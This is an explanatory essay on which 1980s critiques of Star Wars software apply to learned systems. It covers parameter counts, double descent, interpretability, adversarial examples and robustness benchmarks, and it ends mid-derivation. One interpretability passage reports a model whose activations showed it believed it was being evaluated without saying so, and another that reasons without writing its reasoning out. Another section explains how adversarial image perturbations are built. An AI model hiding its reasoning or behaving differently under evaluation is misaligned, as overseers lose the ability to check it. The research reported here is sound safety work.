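# Which software-reliability arguments of the 1980s apply to machine-learned systems

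## The critics' arguments and what a machine-learned system is

In the mid-1980s several computer scientists argued that nobody could write trustworthy software for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile-defence programme known as "Star Wars" that President Reagan announced in March 1983. Their case rested on general claims about how hard software is to specify, test and prove correct, and about how it performs against an enemy who wants it to fail. They had in mind programs that people write line by line. Many important programs, including image classifiers, driverless-car software and language models, now get most of their behaviour from data instead, and it is not obvious which of the old claims apply to them.

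### What the SDI software had to do

Reagan asked scientists for the means to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The designs kept changing. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study that Congress had ordered, describes a first phase that would have used a few high satellites to spot the hot exhaust of rising missiles, hundreds of lower satellites carrying about ten small interceptor rockets each, and thousands of ground-launched rockets to collide with surviving warheads in space. Battle-management software would coordinate all of these. In a full system it would track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had worked. Adams, in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis of 1990, puts the load at thousands of launches, tens of thousands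 of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys, all within the roughly thirty minutes a missile takes to arrive.

Most of the dispute was about the battle-management software, because nothing could make up for its collapse, whereas other kinds of sensor might make up for a software failure in one kind. The Office of Technology Assessment defined a catastrophic failure as a fall to a tenth or less of expected performance, so that a system meant to stop 10,000 warheads would stop at most 1,000. It judged that the chance of such a failure in the first real battle was large enough to take seriously. Officials of the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office in charge, disagreed. They thought adequate testing would be possible, and pointed out that the military had fielded the Minuteman missile without a complete system test. Frederick Brooks, one of the best-known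 writers on software engineering, told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why existing methods could not produce the software. The United States never built the system, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, so no battle or full-scale trial ever settled the dispute.

### The critics

David Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, was the most prominent of the critics. He had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972, had spent more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft, and did not oppose military work. In May 1985, as Parnas recalled in *SDI* (1988), the SDIO invited him to join an advisory panel on battle-management computing, which paid its members $1,000 a day. He attended the first meeting, spent two weeks writing position papers to sort out his thoughts, and resigned on 28 June. The Los Angeles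 Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* described this as the first known resignation by a scientist the office had hired. The same article quotes another panel member, Charles Seitz of Caltech, who was not convinced that the software was either feasible or infeasible. According to Mohr's *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985), the SDIO replied to Parnas that SDI was a research programme meant to find better methods, and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests.

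Most of the arguments below come from the eight short essays that Parnas's papers became, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect twenty more years of research to change this. Part of the disagreement was about the goal. Parnas took Reagan's speech literally and asked whether anyone could have extremely high confidence in the software. The SDIO said that it had never aimed at a leakproof shield. Some of his arguments are weaker if the defence only has to make an attacker unsure of the outcome, but others, such as the one about testing, do not depend much on how reliable the defence must be.

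Brian Cantwell Smith, of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and Stanford, approached the problem through philosophy. In *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), he asked what a mathematical proof about a program can establish. He wrote the paper for a physicians' congress on preventing nuclear war, which opened in Budapest on the day Parnas resigned. Alan Borning studied the computers that warn of nuclear attack. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987), he argued that reliability has to mean more than keeping a system running, since a system can run perfectly and still do something its designers should never have wanted. Nancy Leveson worked on software safety, which was then a very young field. The Office of Technology Assessment counts a 1983 paper by Leveson and Peter Harvey among the first on the subject.

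Smith also belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. The organisation grew out of a discussion group that computer scientists from Xerox and Stanford formed in October 1981, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*. Its members feared nuclear war, but their early arguments were mainly technical. They read military planning documents and criticised the planned uses of computers in battle, as *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* recounts.

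Here are the ten arguments. They are Parnas's except where another name appears.

1. Software becomes harder to get right as it grows and as more of its parts change separately, and the battle-management software would be larger than anything anyone had attempted.
2. An analogue device holds no hidden surprises, because a small change in its input causes only a small change in its output, but a digital program offers no such assurance.
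3. A program that grows by trial and error, with a new rule for every case that the old rules missed, ends up with behaviour that people understand poorly and cannot predict.
4. Nobody could write a trustworthy specification for the software, because too much about the targets, the decoys and the defence's own equipment would remain unknown until the battle.
5. A proof can show only that a program meets its specification, so it gives no assurance where the specification is missing or wrong, and the available methods could not handle programs of this size anyway.
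6. Every program acts on a simplified model of the world, and Smith argued that neither a proof nor a simulation checks that model against the world itself.
7. Software earns trust through use under real conditions, and as Parnas put it in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), actual use could not verify this software.
8. Spare components protect a system only if failures are independent of one another, a condition that Parnas thought SDI could not meet and that Leveson and John Knight tested on separately written versions of one program.
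9. The enemy could change its weapons and tactics on the day of battle, so that software built on assumptions about the attack would face a different attack.
10. A component can do exactly what its specification requires and still help to cause an accident, so Leveson treated safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators.

### How people make a conventional program

Several of these arguments depend on the difference between what people need and what they write down. For a spam filter, for example, the requirement, meaning what people need the system to do in the world, is that junk mail stays out of the inbox and real mail reaches it. That is too vague to program, so someone writes a specification, a statement of required behaviour that anyone can check the program against: *a message goes to the spam folder if its subject line contains the word "free", in capitals or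 not, and the sender is not in the user's address book; otherwise it goes to the inbox.* The code then gives the steps for producing the result the specification describes, and here it might be a single line that searches the subject for "free" and looks up the sender.

A tester then sends the filter a message headed "FREE PRIZE" from a stranger and finds it in the inbox. The programmer forgot to handle capitals, so the code does not meet the specification, and a small change fixes it. Next, a hospital writes to a patient for the first time, under the heading "Your free screening appointment", and the filter puts the message in the spam folder. Here the code meets the specification, but the specification does not match the requirement, so checking the code against the specification cannot find the fault.

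Testing is also limited to the cases someone tries. The Office of Technology Assessment repeats a calculation by John Shore, a software specialist on its advisory panel, about a pocket calculator that adds two eight-digit numbers. Counting negative numbers, there are about $4 \times 10^{16}$ pairs to add, and testing them all at one per second would take around 1.3 billion years. Testers therefore pick a sample. To estimate from the sample how often the program will fail in use, they have to match it to the program's operational profile, the range and frequency of inputs the program will receive.

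Formal verification avoids sampling by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. Such a proof would be easy for the one-line filter, but it would show only that sending the hospital's letter to the spam folder meets the specification.

Engineers also separate reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification for a given time under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and it depends on the component's surroundings as much as on the component. The filter is working reliably when it hides the hospital's letter, but whether the patient is harmed depends on things outside the program, such as whether the hospital phones people who do not reply.

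### How people make a learned system

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers fitted to data, and a learned spam filter can start from the same requirement. Its makers write no rule about the word "free". They collect examples instead, say 10,000 old messages that users have marked as spam or as genuine, and set 2,000 of them aside. For the rest they write a formula with blanks in it. Take a vocabulary of 20,000 words, and let $x_i$ be 1 if a message contains word $i$ and 0 if it does not. The formula gives the message a score,

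$$s = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{20000}x_{20000},$$

and converts the score into a probability that the message is spam, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The blanks are the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$. These are the model's parameters, 20,001 in all. If they all start at zero, every message gets a probability of one half.

Training sets the parameters using a loss function, which measures how wrong an answer is. The usual choice here is $-\ln p$ when the message is spam and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is genuine. This loss is close to zero when the answer is confident and right, and it grows without limit as a wrong answer becomes more confident. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For this formula, $b$ and the weight of each word in the message all change by $\eta(y-p)$, where $y$ is 1 for spam and 0 for genuine mail, and $\eta$ is a step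 size that the makers choose.

Two steps worked by hand show how the weights change, with $\eta = 1$ (far too large in practice, but easy to follow). The first message is spam and contains one word from the vocabulary, "free". Since $p = 0.5$, the weight of "free" rises from 0 to 0.5, and so does $b$. The second message is genuine and contains "free" and "appointment". Its score is 1.0, which gives $p \approx 0.73$, so $b$ and both weights fall by 0.73. The weight of "free" is now −0.23 and that of "appointment" is −0.73. After many passes through the 8,000 messages the weights settle, most likely with "free" counting somewhat towards spam and "appointment" against it. The hospital's letter will then probably get through, although nobody wrote a rule about hospitals. This is not guaranteed, because the outcome depends on the other words in the letter and on which messages were in the collection.

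The 2,000 messages the makers set aside now serve as a held-out test. They have to be new to the model, because a model with enough parameters can do very well on its training examples by memorising them. If the filter gets 40 of the 2,000 wrong, its makers can estimate an error rate of about 2 per cent. The estimate applies to messages of the same kinds, and in the same proportions, as those they collected. This mix is called the training distribution. Next year's junk mail may look different, and such a difference between the cases used to build and test a model and the cases it handles in use is called distribution shift.

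Larger systems use the same method with a more complicated formula. A neural network computes weighted sums in layers, passing the results of each layer through a simple non-linear function before they become the inputs of the next. The chain rule of calculus gives the right direction in which to adjust every parameter. An image classifier takes in the brightness values of pixels and produces a probability for each category. A language model takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers and tasks that a program can mark.

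No document in this process defines which messages are spam. The labels and the loss function serve as a partial specification, fixing the right answer for 8,000 messages but for no others. But the code that trains the model and the code that runs it are still conventional programs, so the critics' arguments apply to them as before.

### How to compare the two

None of the critics was writing about machine-learned systems. Parnas devoted one essay to artificial intelligence, but he was criticizing programs built from the rules of thumb that human experts report. His conclusions about those programs do not apply to learned systems merely because both are called artificial intelligence. A fair comparison requires identifying each argument's premises, checking which are true of learned systems, and then checking whether the conclusion still follows.

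Another of Parnas's arguments, outside the ten, illustrates this. He argued that software becomes reliable only through corrections people make while it is in use, and that the SDI software would therefore be unreliable, because a missile attack would be over before anyone could correct anything. The first premise is about software in general and seems roughly true of the learned spam filter, whose makers will retrain it on the messages it got wrong. The second premise, that there is no time for corrections, is false of both the learned filter and the hand-written one, because a spam filter that makes mistakes on Monday can be repaired by Tuesday. A learned classifier inside an interceptor rocket would leave no more time for repairs than the software Parnas described. Comparisons between learned and hand-written software therefore have to keep the task the same, or they may attribute to learning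 a difference that comes from the task.

Each argument falls into one of four categories. An argument is strengthened if its premises are true of learned systems and at least one is true to a greater degree than it was of hand-written programs. It is unchanged if its premises hold about as well as they did in the 1980s and support the same conclusion. It is weakened if a premise holds only in part, or only for some learned systems, so that a narrower conclusion follows. It has lapsed if a premise it needs is false of learned systems. The conclusion of a lapsed argument may still be true, but it would need a different argument to support it.

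## Program size: ten million lines of missile-defence code, and parameter counts

The argument from size seems the easiest of the ten to apply to machine-learned systems. Smith repeated an estimate that the SDI software would need at least 10 million lines of code, and the largest language models now have trillions of parameters. Smith warned against treating length as a measure of complexity, but he still thought the estimate significant, given that researchers had so far proved correct only programs of up to several hundred lines. Whether a large parameter count is a similar cause for concern depends on why size makes hand-written software unreliable.

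### States, copies and interfaces

Parnas began with the number of states a program can be in. A program's state is the full set of values it holds at one moment, and together with the next input it determines what the program does next. Ten yes-or-no variables give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states, and a tester can try them all. Three hundred give about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

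Computer hardware also has an enormous number of states, yet its circuits mostly work. Parnas attributed this to repetition. A memory chip, for example, contains one small storage cell copied millions of times, so engineers can test the cell exhaustively and trust the copies. Design errors in hardware are usually in the parts that don't repeat. Programmers seldom have a good reason to write the same thing repeatedly, so a large program has far more states than the non-repeating parts of a computer and no repetition to make testing easier.

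The standard remedy is to divide a program into modules small enough for someone to analyse completely. Parnas agreed that this helps, but he thought that the surprises in a real system come from conditions that arise when its many modules interact. So in addition to size and separately changed parts, he blamed the number of interfaces (the agreed ways in which parts exchange data and commands). If every part can exchange data with every other, 10 parts have 45 possible interfaces and 100 parts have 4,950. Interfaces that keep changing make the problem worse. SDI would have had all of these problems, because most of its sensors and weapons needed large programs of their own and new kinds would probably keep arriving after deployment.

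### The Eastport reply

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, responded in December 1985 with its *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The group conceded that software of this size would contain errors, and it judged the designs that contractors had shown it to be infeasible because they called for software too complicated to write and test. But it disagreed with Parnas that anyone had to build those designs. The contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and left the software to be added afterwards, for less than 5 per cent of the total cost. The group preferred to choose a design that kept the software simple and to accept higher hardware costs.

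The group had loose coordination in mind. In a tightly coordinated defence, the software tracks every missile and assigns every weapon, so that no two weapons fire at the same target. In a loosely coordinated one, each weapon platform selects its own targets from what nearby sensors detect, and two platforms sometimes fire at the same missile. In the group's preliminary simulations of the boost phase, the few minutes when a missile's engines are burning, loose coordination took about 20 per cent more shots to destroy the same number of missiles. But the platforms would need to exchange much less information, a software error would affect only one platform or small group, and engineers could test the groups separately and infer how the whole would perform. The group pointed out that planners already reason this way about nuclear missiles. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 trials, they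 expect a similar proportion in a war, because one missile's malfunction doesn't generally cause another's.

This seems a good reply to the part of the argument about interfaces. It is weaker on testing, because test results from one group of platforms apply to the whole system only if the groups fail independently, and a hundred platforms running the same program could all make the same mistake at once. The Eastport group hoped that buying from several vendors would prevent this, and Knight and Leveson's experiment would soon test that expectation. The system also still needed some coordination. To keep too many warheads from converging on one area, the software would have to set priorities among targets across the whole battle, and the Eastport group admitted that engineers could check this part only by simulation. It also wanted an open design that would accept new sensors and weapons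 quickly, the sort of change that worried Parnas. It planned to settle the communication rules first and build everything else around them.

### Lines of code and parameters

Most of a large learned system's size is in its parameters, and the program that uses them can be short. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, and every layer performs the same kind of calculation with different numbers. In a model of this type that represents each token as a list of $d$ numbers, one layer has about $12d^2$ parameters. GPT-3 has $d = 12{,}288$, which gives 1.8 billion parameters per layer and 174 billion for the 96 layers. A programmer could double $d$ by editing one number, which would quadruple the parameters. Andrej Karpathy's *llama2.c* (2023) runs Meta's Llama 2 language models in about 700 lines. A commercial service needs much more code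 to spread the work over many chips and serve many users at once, but that code is conventional software, and the old argument applies to it directly.

Software engineers often count errors per thousand lines of code, but parameters have no comparable error rate. A line of code can be wrong by itself because its author meant it to do something. Nobody meant the weight of "free" in the spam filter to be −0.23, and whether that is a good value depends on the other 20,000 parameters. We therefore can't assign each parameter a small chance of being wrong and conclude that a trillion parameters must contain many errors.

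Parnas's premise about independently changed parts doesn't fit the inside of a model either, since training adjusts all the parameters together against a single loss. Something similar does happen, though, when the makers revise the model. In the worked example, a genuine message about an appointment also changed the weight of "free", and in a large network further training on one subject can alter the answers on another. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley and colleagues at Google, 2015) calls this the principle that changing anything changes everything. A conventional module at least has a boundary where its programmers can hope the effects of a change will stop.

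A network's code has the repetitive structure that Parnas found in chips, but its parameters do not. The cells of a memory chip are all the same circuit, whereas two layers of GPT-3 run the same code with different values for 1.8 billion parameters, so an engineer who tests layer 40 learns very little about layer 41.

### Do more parameters mean more errors?

Statisticians distrusted size for a separate reason, overfitting. A formula with too many adjustable numbers, or parameters, can fit chance details in its training examples and then do badly on new cases. By this standard even the spam filter is suspect, because it has 20,001 parameters and was trained on only 8,000 messages.

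Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, tested how much a network can memorise. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A network with about 1.65 million parameters correctly classified every training photograph and about 86 per cent of the test photographs. The researchers then gave every training photograph a random label and trained the same network from scratch. It again matched every training label, but it correctly classified only about 10 per cent of the test photographs, no better than guessing.

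Random labels contain no pattern, so the second network can only have memorised them. The first network had the same number of parameters, and so the same capacity to memorise, but still did well on new photographs. The difference in their performance therefore can't have been due to parameter count.

In *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) measured how test error changes with the number of parameters. They trained models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Each model combined randomly chosen functions of the pixels, and larger models used more functions. As the number of functions grew, the test error first fell, then climbed to a sharp peak at about 10,000 functions, where the models could just fit every training example, and then fell again. This pattern is called double descent.

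Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters, the inputs are independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the labels contain random errors with variance $\sigma^2$. With $p$ well below $n$, no setting of the parameters fits every label, and the random errors partly cancel. With $p = n$, exactly one setting fits every label, errors included, and it may need huge weights to do so. With $p$ above $n$, infinitely many settings fit. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, ends at the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares, and as $p$ grows there are more small-weight settings to choose from. The average squared error that the bad labels add on new cases is

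$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}\ \text{ for } p < n-1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}\ \text{ for } p > n+1.$$

For 100 training examples this gives:

| Parameters | Added error, in multiples of $\sigma^2$ |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

These figures cover only the effect of the bad labels. A model also makes errors because 100 examples leave a lot undetermined, and extra parameters don't always reduce those errors.

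In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2020) found the same shape in modern networks. They trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network, from very narrow up to the normal width, on CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent of the training labels randomised. As the networks grew wider, the test error fell, rose around the width at which the network could first fit nearly all the training labels, and then fell again. Bad labels made the peak more pronounced, as the regression formula suggests they would.

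Extra parameters can do harm, but mainly near the peak. Large language models differ somewhat, because developers often train them on more tokens than they have parameters and the models never come close to memorising everything. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) provides more direct evidence for these models. Given enough data, ten times as many parameters lowered the loss on new text by about 16 per cent. All of these results concern average error on cases like the training examples, so they do not rule out rare and serious failures, and how parameter count affects the smoothness of a network's output is a separate question. But they are enough to refute the premise that a bigger model must be more faulty.

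### Inspecting a network part by part

Parnas's argument was also about whether people can understand a program. Programmers manage a large program by dividing it into pieces that someone can read, but a trained network doesn't come with a list of such pieces. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks produce their outputs, have spent years looking for them.

The obvious unit to study when interpreting a network is the neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a non-linear function to the result. People could read a network neuron by neuron if each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, but early results were discouraging. A well-known neuron in an image network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and a 2023 OpenAI project found only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.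 The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts using the same ones. Many researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts in the first, and studied the second network instead.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field has misread this evidence. The paper reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. The audits counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent disorder to neurons that grow new branches during training. One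 neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

He compared versions of image networks that differed in size by a factor of 300 and found the neurons broadly legible at every size. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one might have several neurons for different kinds of car. If this holds for language models, a larger model has more parts to read, but each part is no harder to read.

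Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

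*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply from pseudonymous researchers, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs for a single token. The researchers kept the most active neurons, set the others to zero, and allowed the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At a minute per neuron, a person would need more than two working years to go through the neurons the largest model needs for one token. AI agents could do it faster, and Cammarata wants to run experiments at that scale.

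Parnas allowed that someone could fully analyse each module of a well-structured program, but he still expected surprises from the way the modules combined. Likewise, even an auditor who knew what each of 286,000 neurons does would still have to work out what they do together.

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain everything. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that their team at Google DeepMind had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of more immediate problems. A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break networks down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. The team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading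 a model's written reasoning may become a less effective check. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Some newer tools don't need a parts list. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns internal activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which encourages the first copy to put useful information in the text. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model's activations indicated that it thought it was being evaluated, although it had not said so. Training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions,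 so the researchers checked these cases with independent methods. Lindsey considers this kind of translation promising but not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

The size argument is therefore weaker for learned systems. Errors do not multiply with the number of parameters, but the argument is still right that nobody can check the whole by reading the parts, at least for the largest models.

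### The PHP flaws of 2026

The argument is much stronger for conventional programs. PHP, the programming language behind some 70 per cent of websites, has a hand-written core that many people have maintained for decades. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), one of them arose because a request that reached its memory limit at exactly the wrong moment could cause PHP to leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. This is the kind of rare state that Parnas had in mind, and an ordinary test would be unlikely to reach it. Whittaker (2026) points out in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade.

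The flaws were also hard to fix. A security audit found one of them in 2024, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, but nobody then knew how to exploit it, and the developers could not agree on a fix. The faulty code handled nearly every request, and outside programmers had written many extensions that depended on it. The possible repairs risked breaking existing websites, creating new ways to crash a server, or requiring changes to more extensions than anyone could coordinate. Work on a fix stalled and restarted over months.

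AI changed how flaws were found more than how they were fixed. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, whose team had used AI, reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation and made clear how much damage they could do. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. Fixing them then became the top priority of the foundation's security team but still took ten weeks. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that on 19 November the developers had to patch seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix in October.

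## Hidden surprises: Parnas on continuous systems, and image classifiers

PHP's flaws stayed hidden for more than a decade. Parnas thought that engineers who work with analogue devices can rule out such surprises because those devices are continuous. Continuous functions describe what an amplifier does, for example, so on his account a small change in the input always causes a correspondingly small change in the output. If the amplifier works at 1.0 volts and at 1.1 volts, it should also work at 1.05. The engineer has to keep every component within its normal operating range and can check most of the rest by mathematical analysis. Much the same is true of the load on a bridge. In software, however, changing one character of the input can make a program run a branch that nobody has tested. Parnas called this difference fundamental and did not expect better technology to remove it.

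Most neural networks are continuous, like the amplifier. Each layer computes weighted sums, which are continuous, and then typically replaces negative results with zero, which puts a bend in the function but no jump. A chain of continuous functions is continuous, so an image classifier's scores never jump as the pixels change. Its final answer can jump where one category's score overtakes another's, but so can the answer of any device that sorts things into categories, and Parnas had no objection to circuits that switch between a few well-understood states. Yet researchers have found surprises very close to almost every photograph they have tried, even though by Parnas's reasoning an image classifier should have fewer surprises than a hand-written program.

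### The Lipschitz constant

The trouble is that continuity is a weaker property than the one Parnas described. It guarantees that the output will change as little as we like if we make the input change small enough, but it doesn't tell us how small that is. The function $f(x) = 1{,}000{,}000x$ is perfectly continuous. What Parnas needed was a limit on the ratio between the two changes. Mathematicians call the largest such ratio, over all pairs of inputs, the Lipschitz constant:

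$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

The bars stand for a measure of distance, usually straight-line distance. The designers of an amplifier choose its gain, which is in effect its Lipschitz constant, and they can measure it afterwards. An ordinary network's Lipschitz constant is a by-product of training, and the usual loss function rewards right answers on the training images regardless of how the network behaves between them.

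The constant can also grow quickly with depth, because each layer may amplify what the previous one passes on. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) calculated an upper bound for each of the eight main layers of AlexNet, an influential image classifier of 2012. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. The network's true constant may be far lower, so this bound doesn't prove that a small change in the input can have a large effect, though a small bound would have ruled that out.

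### Adding up invisible changes

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that even a single weighted sum can be fragile. Suppose a classifier takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, it has 150,528 inputs, each between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Some weights are positive and some negative, with an average size of 0.01. Ordinary image files store colour values in steps of 1/255, and nobody would see a change of one step.

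Changing one input by one step moves the score by about 0.00004. But someone who knows the weights can raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one, and then all the effects add up:

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9.$$

This is enough to raise the probability from 5 to 95 per cent under the spam filter's formula for turning scores into probabilities.

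If each input instead goes up or down at random, most of the effects cancel. If every weight is exactly 0.01 in size, the score typically moves by only about 0.015, roughly 390 times less. A tester who adds random noise to images would therefore conclude that the classifier is very stable.

The Lipschitz constant of this classifier is only 3.9 if we measure input changes by straight-line distance, because the 150,528 tiny changes add up to a distance of about 1.5. If we measure by the largest change to any one input, the constant is 1,505. So a modest Lipschitz constant is reassuring only if its measure of distance matches what people regard as a small change.

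### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term *adversarial example* for an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. They picked a wrong label and had a computer search for the smallest change to the image that would produce it. They made AlexNet label a series of photographs "ostrich". The average change over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than 2/255. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied.

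They also compared these changes with random noise, using small networks and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Deliberate changes averaging about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of 1.0 made the digits hardly readable to people, but a network still got 51 per cent of them right.

To test whether the effect was an accident of one training run, the researchers split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Changes designed against the first network and scaled up to a size of 0.1 made the second one wrong 43 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent for random noise of the same size.

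Goodfellow and colleagues found a much faster method. Developers use the chain rule to work out which way to adjust each parameter, and an attacker can use it to work out which way to adjust each pixel. Their attack changes every pixel by the same amount, in the direction that increases the network's error. On MNIST, they changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness scale, which is plainly visible but leaves the digits readable. One network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Another network misclassified 87.15 per cent of altered images from a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10.

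A remedy tested in the same paper, adversarial training, adds freshly altered images to the training examples as the model learns. It cut the error rate from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86 to 90 per cent, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

Goodfellow and colleagues took all this as evidence that networks are fragile because they behave almost like the weighted sum in the worked example. That explanation is probably too simple, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly and found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The arithmetic shows that a purely linear classifier can be fragile, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are.

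### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now measure progress by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them within a set limit. The usual limit is 8/255 per colour value for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a larger benchmark with 1,000 categories. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has separate tables for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The CIFAR figures below come from the leaderboard as it stood in April 2026.

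| Benchmark and model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, best | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100, best | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, best | 78.8% | 59–62% |

The last row gives a range because two papers report different figures for the same model. Bunzel (2026) reports 62.12 per cent in *VanillaBench*, and *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) reports 58.92. Such figures tend to fall as attackers improve. RobustBench, for instance, has lowered its figure from 75.28 to 73.10 per cent for a CIFAR-10 model that uses the same technique.

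Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel examined scored on average 8.5 percentage points lower on these images than ordinary networks of the same design. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so progress on these benchmarks seems to have slowed.

A model that passes this test can still surprise people in other ways. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four of the more robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the same two categories. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86 per cent of the time, but each classifier did no better than chance. The chance-level result is partly due to the design,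 since two classifiers that always disagree must average 50 per cent between them. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures agreed with the participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while the participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent.

Parnas's argument from discontinuity doesn't apply to image classifiers, because their scores are continuous. But his conclusion still holds, because nobody has found a way to keep the scores from changing too steeply without losing a good deal of accuracy.

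### Why smoothness takes more parameters

One possible explanation is that the networks are too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting it. Suppose there are $n$ training examples, each a list of $d$ numbers, and a model with $p$ parameters. About $n$ parameters are generally enough to fit the examples. If the labels contain some noise and the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

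$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

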